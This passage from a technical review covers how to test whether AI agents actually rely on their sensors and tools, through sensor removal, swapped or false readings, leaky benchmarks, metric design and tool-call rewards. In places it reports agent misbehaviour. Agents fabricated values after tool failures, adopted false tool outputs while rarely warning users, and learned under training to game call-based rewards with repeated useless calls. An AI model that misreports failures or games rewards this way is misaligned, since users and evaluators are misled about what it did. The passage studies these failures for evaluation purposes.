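| Claude Opus 5 | 152 (54.3%) | 85 (30.4%) |
| Doubao-2.1 | 42 (15.0%) | 15 (5.4%) |

All four models did much worse in passive episodes, which gave them more images but less control. Their success at placing objects fell most. Qwen3.8-max put a cube in a bowl in 85% of active episodes and 5% of passive ones, while its success at grasping fell far less. The five fixed views may show an object well enough for a model to grasp it, but may not show the gap between the gripper and the bowl.

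This is good evidence that camera control matters in these tasks, but it doesn't show why. An active agent could move in small steps to viewpoints that the passive agent never received. The passive agent also had to combine five images at once, which may be difficult in itself. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities. Researchers could separate them by replaying an active agent's camera positions to a second agent that can't choose its own.

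Camera control gave Qwen3.8-max a net gain of 83 successful episodes. The paper doesn't report paired counts, so we can't tell whether camera control fixed 83 failures and caused no new ones, or fixed 120 and caused 37 new ones.

### Benchmarks that leak the answer

A no-sensor control tests the benchmark as well as the agent. In the mirror benchmark, most models did much worse without the mirror, so the task mostly required it. If an agent does well without its sensor, it is probably getting the information another way.

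In an older example, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) used *Habitat 2.0*, a simulator for household robots, to train a robot to pick up one object from a cluttered surface. Versions without cameras, which could sense only the position of their own arm, succeeded in 78% of episodes in new room layouts. The main version, which had cameras and trained for longer, reached 86.3%.

The blind robot could do this because the task description included the coordinates of the target. Any object within 15 centimetres of the gripper also snapped into it, so the robot didn't need a precise grasp. It moved its arm slowly and felt its way past the clutter. The cameras still improved safety. Blind robots exceeded the limit on contact force twice as often as sighted ones, and picked up the wrong object three times as often.

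With always-on cameras, the sighted robot would have had a consultation rate of 100% on this task. That figure would not have shown that most of the successes were possible without looking.

A tool can leak information too. Agents that play Minecraft often use commands such as "mine diamond ore". *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code behind such a command usually searches the game's internal map and walks the agent to the nearest match, even if the ore is buried and the agent has never seen it. The agent then appears to have found a diamond that the tool located.

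Yi and colleagues compared the usual tools, which leak information the agent has not discovered, with a version they built that uses only information about what the agent has seen or touched. Each model played 50 runs of one game hour with each version. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs with the restricted tools and in 76% to 94% with the usual ones. The strongest model tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72% of runs with the restricted tools, less often than any of the three weaker models with the usual tools. A ranking that mixed results from the two versions would therefore not reliably show which models are stronger.

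The researchers then restricted what the model could see and ask about, but let the tools read the hidden map while they ran. The tools' access alone restored 70% of the difference in score for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 98% for GLM 5.3 Flash. A designer who checks only the model's input would miss most of the leak. For example, in 737 of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's 851 calls to one tunnelling command, the command returned a target's coordinates before the agent had broken any blocks.

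To confirm that the difference came from searching, Yi and colleagues ran the stages of the game separately with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. The model succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with restricted tools and 149 of 150 with the usual tools in stages with nothing hidden to find. In stages that required finding something hidden, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts with restricted tools and 125 of 150 with the usual tools. The restricted search was hard but possible, since people with the same commands and limited information found the diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for the model.

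Yi and colleagues also describe a test for leaks that needs no AI model. They build two worlds that differ only in something the agent has never seen, such as which of two sealed spots contains the ore, and run the same fixed script in both. A tool that behaves differently in the two worlds has read hidden information.

Answers can also leak through the task description, as in Habitat 2.0, or through a list of permitted actions, as in the text-based household benchmark ALFWorld. A no-sensor control may miss a leak inside the tool itself, because removing the tool also removes the leak. The comparison would then show a large gain from the tool without showing that the gain came from leaked information.

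### What changes when a channel disappears

Removing a sensor or tool puts an agent in a situation it may never have met in training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this about their tool-free runs, in which the length of the agents' output changed considerably. DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 904 tokens (short pieces of text) per MathVision problem with its tools and 1,626 without them. On V* Bench, the average fell from 354 to 56. On MathVision, the tool-free agent may have made up for missing calculations with longer reasoning, so its score isn't just the original score minus the information from the tools.

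Training a new model without the tool avoids the unfamiliar situation but tests something different. The blind robots in Habitat 2.0 never had cameras, so their 78% shows what an agent can learn to do without vision, not how a sighted robot would perform if its cameras failed. The sighted robot might well do much worse. The retrained agent is the better control for a benchmark designer who wants to know whether a task requires a sensor, but someone who operates a particular robot would learn more by removing the sensor from that robot.

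Tool-free runs can also show what training has changed. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) used them to study models that learn to crop and enlarge images. Most of the improvement came from the models' own ability, which remained without the tool. In tool use, training mainly made the tool less harmful and did little to increase the number of errors it corrected. Without the tool-free runs, all of the improvement could have been mistaken for better tool use.

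Even a perfectly matched control measures whether a sensor or tool was needed, not whether it was used. Suppose the leaking valve always has a worn seal, and the valve robot can identify it from either the seal or the gas readings. The robot follows the readings when it has the detector, and does just as well by inspecting the seals when it doesn't. The detector's net gain is zero, although the readings determined the robot's choice in every episode where it had them.

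DeepEyesV2 seems to have often used information from its tools that it could have managed without. Guo and colleagues had a judge model identify tool calls that returned new, correct information which the agent then used properly. On 59.7% of the questions with such calls, the agent also answered correctly without its tools. This figure depends on the judge's labels, which may have been too generous in some cases, although a manual check of a 40% sample broadly supported them.

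## Altering a reading to see whether behaviour follows it

A robot that could manage without its gas detector may still rely on it. To test this, an evaluator can let the robot take readings as usual but change the values it receives. Suppose valve 4 is leaking, but the harness swaps the readings for valves 2 and 4, so that the robot receives 140 parts per million at valve 2 and 3 at valve 4. A robot that follows its detector will close valve 2, while one that looks for worn seals will still close valve 4. Because the task and the robot's calls are unchanged, any change in behaviour beyond random variation must come from the swapped values.

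Both the next action and the final choice are worth comparing. The next action is the cleaner comparison because nothing else has had time to change. By the final choice, the robot may have taken a second reading, noticed a mismatch or run out of steps.

### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity is the change in the probability of an action when the reading changes:

**sensitivity = P(action | altered reading) − P(action | original reading)**

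The action should be the one the altered reading calls for. To estimate the two probabilities, the evaluator saves the episode just before the reading arrives and continues it many times with each version of the reading. If the robot closes valve 2 in 1 of 20 continuations with the original values and in 16 of 20 with the swapped ones, its sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

An edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the reading at valve 6 from 3 to 4 parts per million, provides a control. If the robot's choices shift as much after this edit as after the swap, the robot is probably reacting to something other than the location of the leak.

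*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reverses the test by keeping what the agent has seen and replacing the task, so that the next action in the original record becomes wrong. As fine-tuning went on, agents chose that action more often.

### Blank, random and plausible false readings

| What comes back | For the valve robot | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | No value at any valve | How the agent copes with missing information |
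| Random | Values recorded in another room | Whether the agent needs readings that fit the scene |
| Plausible but false | The values for valves 2 and 4 swapped | Whether the choice follows the content |

Only the plausible false reading lets an evaluator predict a particular new action. With the other two, the evaluator can see that behaviour changed but usually can't say what the agent should have done instead.

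Replacing a sensor's readings with blank ones can also make an agent seem to rely on the sensor much more than it does. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) trained simulated robot arms to pick up a cube using colour images and depth maps, which give the distance to each point in view. They then replaced the depth maps with a single uniform value or with maps from another scene. The table shows the effect on success, in percentage points, for policies with three different image encoders.

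| Encoder | Drop with blank depth | Drop with another scene's depth | Blank depth compared with a policy trained without depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4 | 8.1 | −30.5 |
| DINOv2 | 34.9 | 29.8 | −24.9 |
| MoGe-2 | 51.8 | 33.2 | −41.8 |

Policies that never had depth did far better than those given blank maps, so losing the depth information can't explain most of the drop. Rasool and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the drop may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. They therefore report reliance (the loss when depth is replaced) separately from benefit (the gain over a policy trained without depth). The benefit was only about 10 points. Tests that substitute depth from another scene may understate the effect of losing correct depth, because a map of a similar table with a cube on it could be partly right.

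A language model agent responds differently to a blank result depending on whether an error message comes with it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response included an error message, the agents reported the failure honestly.

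An agent may also recover the information in a blanked reading from another source. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, studied an agent that uses a tool to find evidence of disease in chest X-rays. Masking the region the tool had picked did not change the tool's score, because the tool picked another region. The researchers then masked the evidence in 77 cases where the agent had adopted it, and the agent's Brier score, a measure of error in its probabilities, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the evidence was integral to the agent's decisions. Masking a random region of the same size would be a useful check on that conclusion. The agent was also a poor forecaster, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

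### An audit of models that zoom into images

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, altered what six models received when they zoomed into a photo. Each reading is a crop, an enlarged part of the image. The researchers intervened at three levels:

- **Policy:** they compared each model with and without its tool.
- **Trajectory:** they replaced every crop during a run with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image.
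- **Step:** they replaced one crop and measured how the model's preference among the answers changed.

Across five benchmarks of fine visual detail, having the tool changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +21.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent on V* Bench, which has 191 questions.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Black crops | Random-crop runs that hit the call limit |
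|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 61.8 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question, and replacing its crops had no clear effect, so it seems to have made little use of them. The similar result for Thyme is much weaker evidence, because Thyme averaged 0.1 calls per question and so rarely received an altered crop.

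The last three models lost 48 to 64 points with random crops, partly because they often noticed that the crop wasn't what they had requested and tried again until they ran out of calls. Mini-o3 went from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy with random crops rose to 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. The original drop is therefore weak evidence that the models relied heavily on what they saw.

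Losing useful evidence can't be the main reason for the remaining drop, although the researchers interpret it that way while allowing for other reactions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no crops, so going without them accounts for only about 7 of the 18 points still missing, and for Mini-o3 about 5 of 51. The wrong crops apparently lowered scores further, perhaps by distracting the models or filling their input with failed attempts.

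Wang and colleagues considered replaying each original run with different images, which would have taken less compute. They rejected this method because the model's reasoning after each crop describes the image. If a model wrote "the glove is blue rubber" after the real crop, that sentence would still be in its input after the image was replaced, and later steps could rely on it. Replaying only the crop coordinates would remove these descriptions, but it would also stop the model from adapting its next call to the image it had just received. The researchers therefore altered the crops while each run was in progress.

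The step-level test avoids most of these reactions. The researchers pause a run when a crop arrives, insert the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability the model gives to each option. They do this once with the real crop and three times with random ones, keeping everything before the crop the same:

**gap = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)**

**visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − average gap after random crops**

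The test needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers could run it only on open models. The table shows average changes in the gap on V* Bench.

| Model | Change after a real crop | Change after a random crop | Visual evidence gain | Calls with a gain or loss under 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.412 | +0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | +0.113 | +0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
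| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.200 | +0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes's preference for the right answer rose almost as much after an irrelevant random crop as after its own crop, so most of the rise came from making the call or from the way the researchers measured it. Without the random crops for comparison, each call would have appeared to provide a lot of useful information. A small gain can also mean that the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Qwen3-VL-8B had a gap above 0.95 before 64% of its calls, and those calls added almost nothing. The other calls had an average gain of 0.55.

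Wang and colleagues then sorted the runs into four groups. In the first, the model made no calls. In "Calling Without Looking", the model was already sure before its first call, or no crop raised the gap by at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", a crop helped but the model kept calling after it was sure, or hit the limit. The remaining runs, labelled "Calibrated", made up 7.9% of runs for DeepEyes, 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.0% for Mini-o3. The researchers conclude that the tool's benefit comes mainly from this minority, and that an overall gain in accuracy gives an illusion of effective tool use.

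That result partly follows from how the runs are grouped. A run counts as calibrated only if a crop made the model favour the correct answer, and such runs will tend to end correctly. A crop that pushed the model firmly towards a wrong answer can put its run under "Calling Without Looking", even though the crop's content clearly had an effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B's incorrect runs, even the most helpful crop had an average gain of −0.43. The conclusion also fits some models better than others. For Mini-o3, having the tool raised accuracy by 7.3 points in the calibrated runs and by 5.5 points in the "Calling Without Looking" runs, a difference of only 1.8 points.

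### A household benchmark that a fixed routine can solve

Information often reaches an agent through more than one channel, and altering only one of them can make the agent seem to ignore the information. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found this in ALFWorld, where agents do household tasks described in text. At each step, the agent receives a description of what it sees and a list of permitted actions. If there is a bowl in cabinet 4, the description mentions it and the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4".

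The first test on ALFWorld used a script with no language model. The script visits cabinets, shelves and other places in an order based on how often they held the target object in the training games. It checks each place for the target and, after finding it, follows a fixed recipe for the task. The script solved all 134 games in unseen rooms, taking 9.7 steps on average, while the expert program supplied with the benchmark solved 90.3%. A version that read only the list of actions also solved all 134. A high score on ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent observes its surroundings closely.

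Their set of tests, LOOKOUT, changes whole episodes in four ways:

- **Blind** empties every description but keeps the true list.
- **Decoy** adds an action for taking the target to the list at every location, whether or not the target is there.
- **Slip** makes 30% of manipulations fail, with "Nothing happens" as the only feedback.
- **Hint** adds a location for the target to the task, which may be true or false.

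The table shows success rates (%) on the unseen games for two Qwen2.5 models and for versions trained on ALFWorld with three reinforcement learning methods (PPO, GRPO and GiGPO).

| Agent | Standard | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy | True hint | False hint | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 73.9 | 34.3 | 41.8 |
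| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 77.6 | 38.8 | 52.2 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 91.8 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| 7B, untrained | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 36.6 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 99.3 | 64.9 | 87.3 |

The strongest agent, 7B with GiGPO, still succeeded in 74.6% of games when it could see nothing, but in only 23.9% when the list was unreliable too. It could therefore use either channel to make up for the other. Someone who ran only the blind test might wrongly conclude that it barely used the descriptions.

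Chen and Chen also measured sensitivity at single steps, on 1,376 saved game states. They edited the description, the list or both so that the correct next action changed, for example by adding the target to an empty cabinet. The strongest agent's sensitivity was 0.50 to edits of the description alone, 0.25 to edits of the list alone and 0.69 to edits of both. The 1.5B agent trained with GiGPO was instead more sensitive to the list (0.44) than to the description (0.24).

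The strongest agent largely ignored reports that an action had failed. When the researchers changed the feedback after a successful action to "Nothing happens", sensitivity was 0.03. In the slip test, the agent immediately retried only 13 of 403 failed actions. Slips still lowered its score by only 4.5 points, because it usually discovered the failure later, when the next manipulation wasn't possible, and had enough steps left to recover. The script that solved every standard game could not recover this way, and its score fell to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens" raised it back to 100%.

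The false hint lowered the strongest agent's score by 26.9 points. In every unseen game, the agent went to the named place first, which was reasonable because the hint was part of its instructions. One wasted visit should matter little in a game with 50 steps, so the larger problem was probably its failure to resume an effective search afterwards. As Chen and Chen point out, the agents had never encountered slips or decoys in training, so they may have failed partly from lack of practice.

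### When false feedback raises success

A false reading doesn't always lower success. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave agents the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. Agents have to work out from their own attempts which order to move the parts in, and move the target part within 20 actions.

OpenAI's o1, now an old model, made ten attempts on a real robot arm with each of three kinds of observation: colour images, images with depth, and an exact text description of every part. It succeeded eight times with each. It misjudged the results of its actions about 22% of the time with colour images and 5% with the exact description. Yet it was slowest with the exact description, reaching eight successes by the fifteenth action, compared with the eleventh for colour images. Ten attempts are too few to establish a difference in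 speed of this size.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping, and tested this in a text-only simulation. They used a different model, GPT-4o, and told it the opposite of its action's true result with a probability between 0% and 60%. The model made 30 attempts at each probability. Its success rate was 23.3% with accurate feedback, peaked at about 66% when 40% of the feedback was false, and then declined.

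The likely explanation is that accurate feedback can keep the agent repeating itself. If the agent tries to move a blocked part, nothing changes, so it receives the same description again and tends to make the same choices. A false report changes its input, which may lead it to try something else. Zenkri and Brock counted loops, which are sequences of at least three actions repeated within an attempt. Loops were most common with accurate feedback and about 26% less common at the 40% level, and attempts with more loops succeeded less often. These are correlations, which the researchers present as a plausible mechanism rather than an explanation of the robot's results.

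The agent is very unlikely to have succeeded by understanding the feedback better, because a yes-or-no report that is false 40% of the time carries at most 3% of the information in a reliable one. An agent that picked parts at random would be a good comparison, since it would also avoid loops. Better information can thus lower success when an agent has a bad habit that errors interrupt. The same agent might gain from accurate feedback if the harness stopped it from repeating failed sequences.

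The Lockbox result is also a clear case where the outcome depended on a reading the agent had not understood. The random crops were another, because they made models keep trying until they ran out of calls. An agent shows understanding only if its choice changes in the direction the altered reading implies.

Even a policy whose behaviour follows the reading may not succeed. *How Force Enters Matters* (Lee, 2026) tests two policies for a robot that lowers a suction cup onto a case of battery cells and must stop before the force exceeds 15 newtons. Lee inserted force readings recorded at first contact into moments before contact. On the real robot, this cancelled 67% of the planned descent for a standard policy and 32% for a redesigned one. But the standard policy pressed too hard in all three of its real attempts, while the redesigned one succeeded in all nine.

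In recorded episodes, raising the inserted force from 8 to 12 newtons reduced the standard policy's response from 36% of its descent to 28%, but increased the redesigned policy's from 31% to 115%, at which point it would back away. The standard policy had apparently learned to respond to forces like those in its training examples, and responded less as the danger grew. Testing only at 8 newtons would have favoured the standard policy, so it is best to test sensitivity over the whole range of readings that matter.

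### Readings that a sensible agent might reject

An agent that doesn't act on an altered reading may have understood it and decided it was wrong. If the detector shows 50,000 parts per million at valve 2, checking the detector makes more sense than closing the valve. An agent whose behaviour changes little after an absurd reading is therefore not necessarily ignoring its sensor, and the test is poor evidence that it is.

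Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much plausibility matters in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They had 14 models answer 418 questions using web search, and rewrote the search results to contain a wrong answer. The examples below are for a question about the current German chancellor.

| Kind of false answer | Example | Share of runs that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
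| Invented | "Teslan Fengrave" | 36.9% |
| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% |

On questions the models could answer correctly without searching, they still adopted a plausible false answer from the search results 56.4% of the time. An evaluator who used only unrelated answers could instead conclude that agents pay little attention to search results.

An agent may distrust a reading and still act on it. In a test with false results from a code tool, two Qwen reasoning models questioned the false value in many runs but still gave it as their answer. In runs where they adopted a plausible false value, the models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time, and included the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Across the search and code tests, models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained the false content. Doubts and repeat checks are therefore worth recording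 separately from the final choice.

The result also depends on whether a repeated check returns the true reading. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) built data-analysis tasks in which a tool returns a plausible error, such as the highest revenue with the wrong shop's name, while the source table stays correct. GPT agents' success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67% across three harnesses. When only the first result is false, an agent can find the truth by repeating its work, whether or not it doubted that result. Tao and Yin found that simply running the agent a second time was a strong remedy in this case. When later results are also false, agents may check and still adopt the wrong answer. A one-off alteration is better for testing whether doubt leads to recovery, while a persistent alteration is better for testing whether the agent's choice follows the reading.

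They also report that the false result reached the agent in 74% to 86% of runs. Any test of altered readings should report this figure. It would have made clear why the result for Thyme is so uninformative.

The safest way to make an altered reading credible is to choose one that would be true in another version of the same task. Lee's inserted forces came from real contacts, and Chen and Chen kept the game's exact wording and the alphabetical order of its list. In the plant room, the evaluator could swap values between two valves with similar seals, so that the camera image doesn't contradict the new reading. The swap should also cover every channel that reports the same fact, including any written summary of earlier readings.

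In a simulator, the evaluator can also move the leak itself to valve 2 without changing anything the robot can see. The detector's new reading is then true, so a robot that still closes valve 4 can't be excused for distrusting it. SafeActBench's contradicted records similarly changed the facts of the case.

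## Designing and reporting a set of metrics that shows whether information was used

An evaluator can remove a sensor to test whether an agent needs it, and alter the sensor's readings to test whether the agent follows them. Planning both tests together makes it possible to distinguish two agents with identical consultation and success rates. The task has to be designed before the metrics, because good metrics can't make up for a task that an agent can solve without the sensor.

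### Building the test

The reading should be necessary and sufficient for the right choice. It is necessary if an agent without it can only guess. In the plant room, the evaluator would fit identical seals to all six valves, pick the leaking valve at random for each episode, and keep its number out of the prompt and the list of permitted actions. A strong model with no detector should choose correctly about one time in six. The reading is sufficient if anyone who interprets it correctly can make the right choice. A short script that takes all six readings and closes the valve with the highest one should succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, some of the agents' failures will come from noisy readings or jammed valves.

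The next step is to define what counts as a consultation before anyone sees the results. For this task, it could be that the robot receives a concentration reading from the leaking valve before it closes any valve. Choosing the definition later is risky because the same logs can produce very different rates under different definitions. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether any of an agent's crops contained the object that the question asked about. Among correct answers on V* Bench, at least one crop contained the object in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. Counting crop calls would have credited many of the other correct answers with a consultation too.

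Each time the robot acts, the harness should prompt it for its estimate of which valve is leaking, so that the evaluator can score the steps after the reading. The mirror benchmark does much the same with body colour.

The evaluator then runs each agent in three arms that share the same room layouts, starting positions and time limit:

- **True readings:** the detector works normally.
- **No detector:** the harness removes it and any mention of it in the prompt.
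- **False readings:** the harness swaps the values of the leaking valve and one other valve for the whole episode.

The number of episodes depends on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates in two arms and *n* is the number of episodes in each, the 95% interval for the difference extends this far either way:

**margin = 1.96 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) ÷ *n*]**

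With success rates near 50%, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 190 episodes per arm, and a margin of 5 points requires about 770. Testing new room layouts provides more information than repeating runs in old ones, because runs in the same room tend to succeed or fail together.

Results should appear as counts, such as "60 of 100", with intervals. When several measures come from the same tasks, resampling whole tasks is often the easiest way to get the intervals. *Beyond Task Success* does this by drawing tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference between models many times. On 158 tasks that both models solved, GPT-6 Astra made 3.77 fewer calls on average than GPT-6.1 Terra, with an interval from 2.83 to 4.78. Qwen4-Max made 0.26 fewer calls than its predecessor on 127 shared tasks, but the interval included zero.

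### Two agents with the same scores

Suppose two robots, A and B, each run 100 episodes in every experimental arm. An episode ends when the robot closes a valve, and it succeeds if that valve is the leaking one. The counts are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the detector | 95 | 95 |
| Succeeded with true readings | 60 | 60 |
| Succeeded without the detector | 58 | 34 |
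| Chose the leaking valve despite false readings | 58 | 21 |

The first two rows can't distinguish the robots. The other two differ greatly.

Sensitivity, measured here as the fall in correct choices when the readings are false, is 60 − 58 = 2 points for A and 60 − 21 = 39 points for B. The margin for A is 1.96 × √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ 100], or about 14 points, and the same calculation gives about 12 points for B. A's true sensitivity could be from −12 to 16 points, and B's from 27 to 51. The difference between the two robots is 37 points, with a margin of about 18, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

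B depends on its detector. The detector raises B's success by 26 points, with a margin of 13, and false readings push success below what B achieves with no readings. Counting how often B closed the valve that the false readings pointed to would help show how they affected it. If B did so in most of its 79 wrong choices, it was following the detector, but if those choices were spread evenly over the five wrong valves, about 16 each, the false readings probably disrupted its choices without directing them.

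A gained almost nothing from its detector and barely reacted when the readings were false. But A chose correctly 58 times without a detector, when guessing would give about 17, so it must have had another clue, perhaps worn seals. The task therefore doesn't meet the requirement that the reading be necessary. Before concluding that A can't use a detector, the evaluator should remove the clue and run A again with true readings. If A falls to about 17 successes, it isn't using the detector. If it stays near 60, it can use the detector but relied on the easier clue in the earlier runs.

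A's sensitivity could still be as high as 16 points, so the 100 episodes don't prove that it is zero. Pairing the episodes by room can narrow the interval without running more episodes. Suppose A chose correctly with true readings but not with false ones in 6 rooms, and with false readings but not with true ones in 4. The formula for paired runs then gives a margin of about 6 points instead of 14.

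### From patterns to causes

B relies on its detector but still fails 40 times out of 100, and the step records can show why. In the table below, each failed episode belongs to the first row that fits it. The last row is an exception because it describes a whole set of episodes.

| Cause | Pattern | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked | No reading comes back | Require a reading before the robot can close a valve |
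| Looked at the wrong thing | Readings come back, but not from the leaking valve | Improve the search, or give the robot a list of valves it hasn't checked |
| Did not extract it | The right reading is in view, but the robot names another valve or none | Present the reading as plain text |
| Did not act on it | The robot names the leaking valve but goes to another | Repeat its stated conclusion when it chooses an action |
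| Did not finish | The robot goes to the leaking valve but doesn't shut it in time | Let a script do the driving and turning |
| Did not need it | Success hardly changes without the detector | Remove the other clues and test again |

The suggested changes also test the diagnosis. If a robot seemed unable to read the display and giving it plain text doesn't help, the problem is something else.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* sorts real failures in a similar way. It covers 370 questions that a Qwen2.5-VL model got wrong without its zoom tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong with it. In 271 of them, the model never called the tool. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of these and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. They also labelled the remaining 99 failures, in which the model did call the tool. It cropped the wrong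 place in 52 and answered wrongly from a good crop in 37. In the other 10, the crop was in the right place but the object was still too small or unclear.

If the 100 labelled cases are typical, about 60% of the 370 failures belong in the "never looked" row, 14% in "looked at the wrong thing" and 10% in "did not extract it". The last 10 cases fit none of the rows because the reading itself wasn't sufficient. Prompting the model to zoom more often would address the largest group, although the model might then crop the wrong place.

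### Whether process metrics should count towards the score

A single score is convenient, and developers have little reason to improve the process if the score leaves it out. That is the best argument for Gritta and colleagues' compliance score, particularly in fields where skipping a check is itself a fault. But a combined score can hide the difference the evaluator set out to find. If success and consultation were weighted equally, robots A and B would both score 77.5.

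*Beyond Task Success* measures whether tool calls were useful separately from whether the task was solved. For each of its 191 tasks, people listed the facts and intermediate results that a solution might need. A tool call counts as effective if it is the first to establish one of these, or if a later effective call uses its output. The effective interaction rate is the share of calls in successful runs that are effective. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 harder tasks, but Astra's rate was 52.4% and Kimi's was 33.9%. Astra also averaged 26 calls per task, compared with Kimi's 62. A user who pays for every call would therefore prefer Astra, but there is no reason to rate Kimi lower if only the answers matter.

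The researchers caution that a match with their list doesn't show that the agent understood or relied on a result, and that the list may omit useful exploration. These are good reasons to use the rate to explain how the model worked rather than to count it toward the model's score.

Process and outcome metrics should usually be reported in separate columns, unless the process is part of what the user asked for, as when a company requires proof of a duplicate charge before a refund. In that case, the benchmark should treat the check as a pass-or-fail condition and publish the plain success rate beside it. A weighted average would let an agent make up for a skipped safety check with good results elsewhere.

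### What happens when training rewards the calls

A metric that counts towards a score can also become a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in higher-reward attempts. If tool calls add to the reward, the model may learn to make calls that don't help with the task.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer chemistry questions with tools. One version was rewarded only for covering the required calls. It covered 98% of the required tools, the highest of any version, but in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer. It averaged 18.33 calls, about half of them repeats, on questions that needed an average of 3.15. When the reward also included precision, so that unnecessary calls lowered it, the average fell to about three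 calls and every episode ended with an answer.

Even the better reward did not score the final answer. After the models had learned from worked examples, further training on this reward improved all three models' tool-call scores. The share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5% for one Qwen model and from 65.5% to 68.0% for another, but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's drop was 11 questions out of 200 and could be due to chance, but a report of only the tool-call scores would have shown improvement for all three models.

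Rewarding tool calls only when the answer is correct doesn't solve the problem either. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained the zooming model Mini-o3 on questions about the positions of objects in photos. Early in training, the model used its zoom tool in about 20% of attempts. The table shows tool use at the end of training and accuracy on a benchmark of 5,250 questions.

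| Training | Attempts with a tool call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Extra reward for correct answers with a tool call | 100% | 59.9% |
| Tools banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Reward for correct answers, with varied attempts encouraged | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied attempts encouraged, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The bonus raised the consultation rate from 2% to 100%, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. On a second benchmark, the model with the bonus scored 74.5%, below its score of 77.6% before this training. It also made about three times as many crops as the model without the bonus, but they overlapped just as much, so it mostly kept cropping the same places.

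The model with the highest accuracy had almost stopped using its tool. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools act as scaffolding, meaning that using them early in training helps a model learn to answer without them. If they are right, a low consultation rate after training doesn't show that the tool was worthless during training. Gaps of about a point could come from chance in a single training run, but the five-point gap between the last two rows is harder to explain that way.

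Rewards can also suppress tool use. *S1-VL* (2026) first trained its model for scientific images with a tool reward that gave full marks for making no calls, and the model learned never to use a tool. The revised reward gave nothing for no calls, full marks for one and less for each further call, plus a bonus for using any tool. This kept the model from abandoning tools, but rewarding one call on every question could also teach a model to make one whether or not it needs to.

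### Rewards for calls that help

Other rewards depend on what a call returns. Hou and colleagues used a judge model to reward crops that contained useful evidence. They gave this reward less weight than the reward for a correct answer, and kept it close to zero on tasks that needed no visual search. Average accuracy was 54.2% on reasoning benchmarks and 69.7% on perception benchmarks, compared with 51.2% and 67.5% when they rewarded only correct answers. The share of runs with a relevant crop also rose well above that of other agents, but this is roughly what they rewarded, and the increase doesn't show that the agent used the crops.

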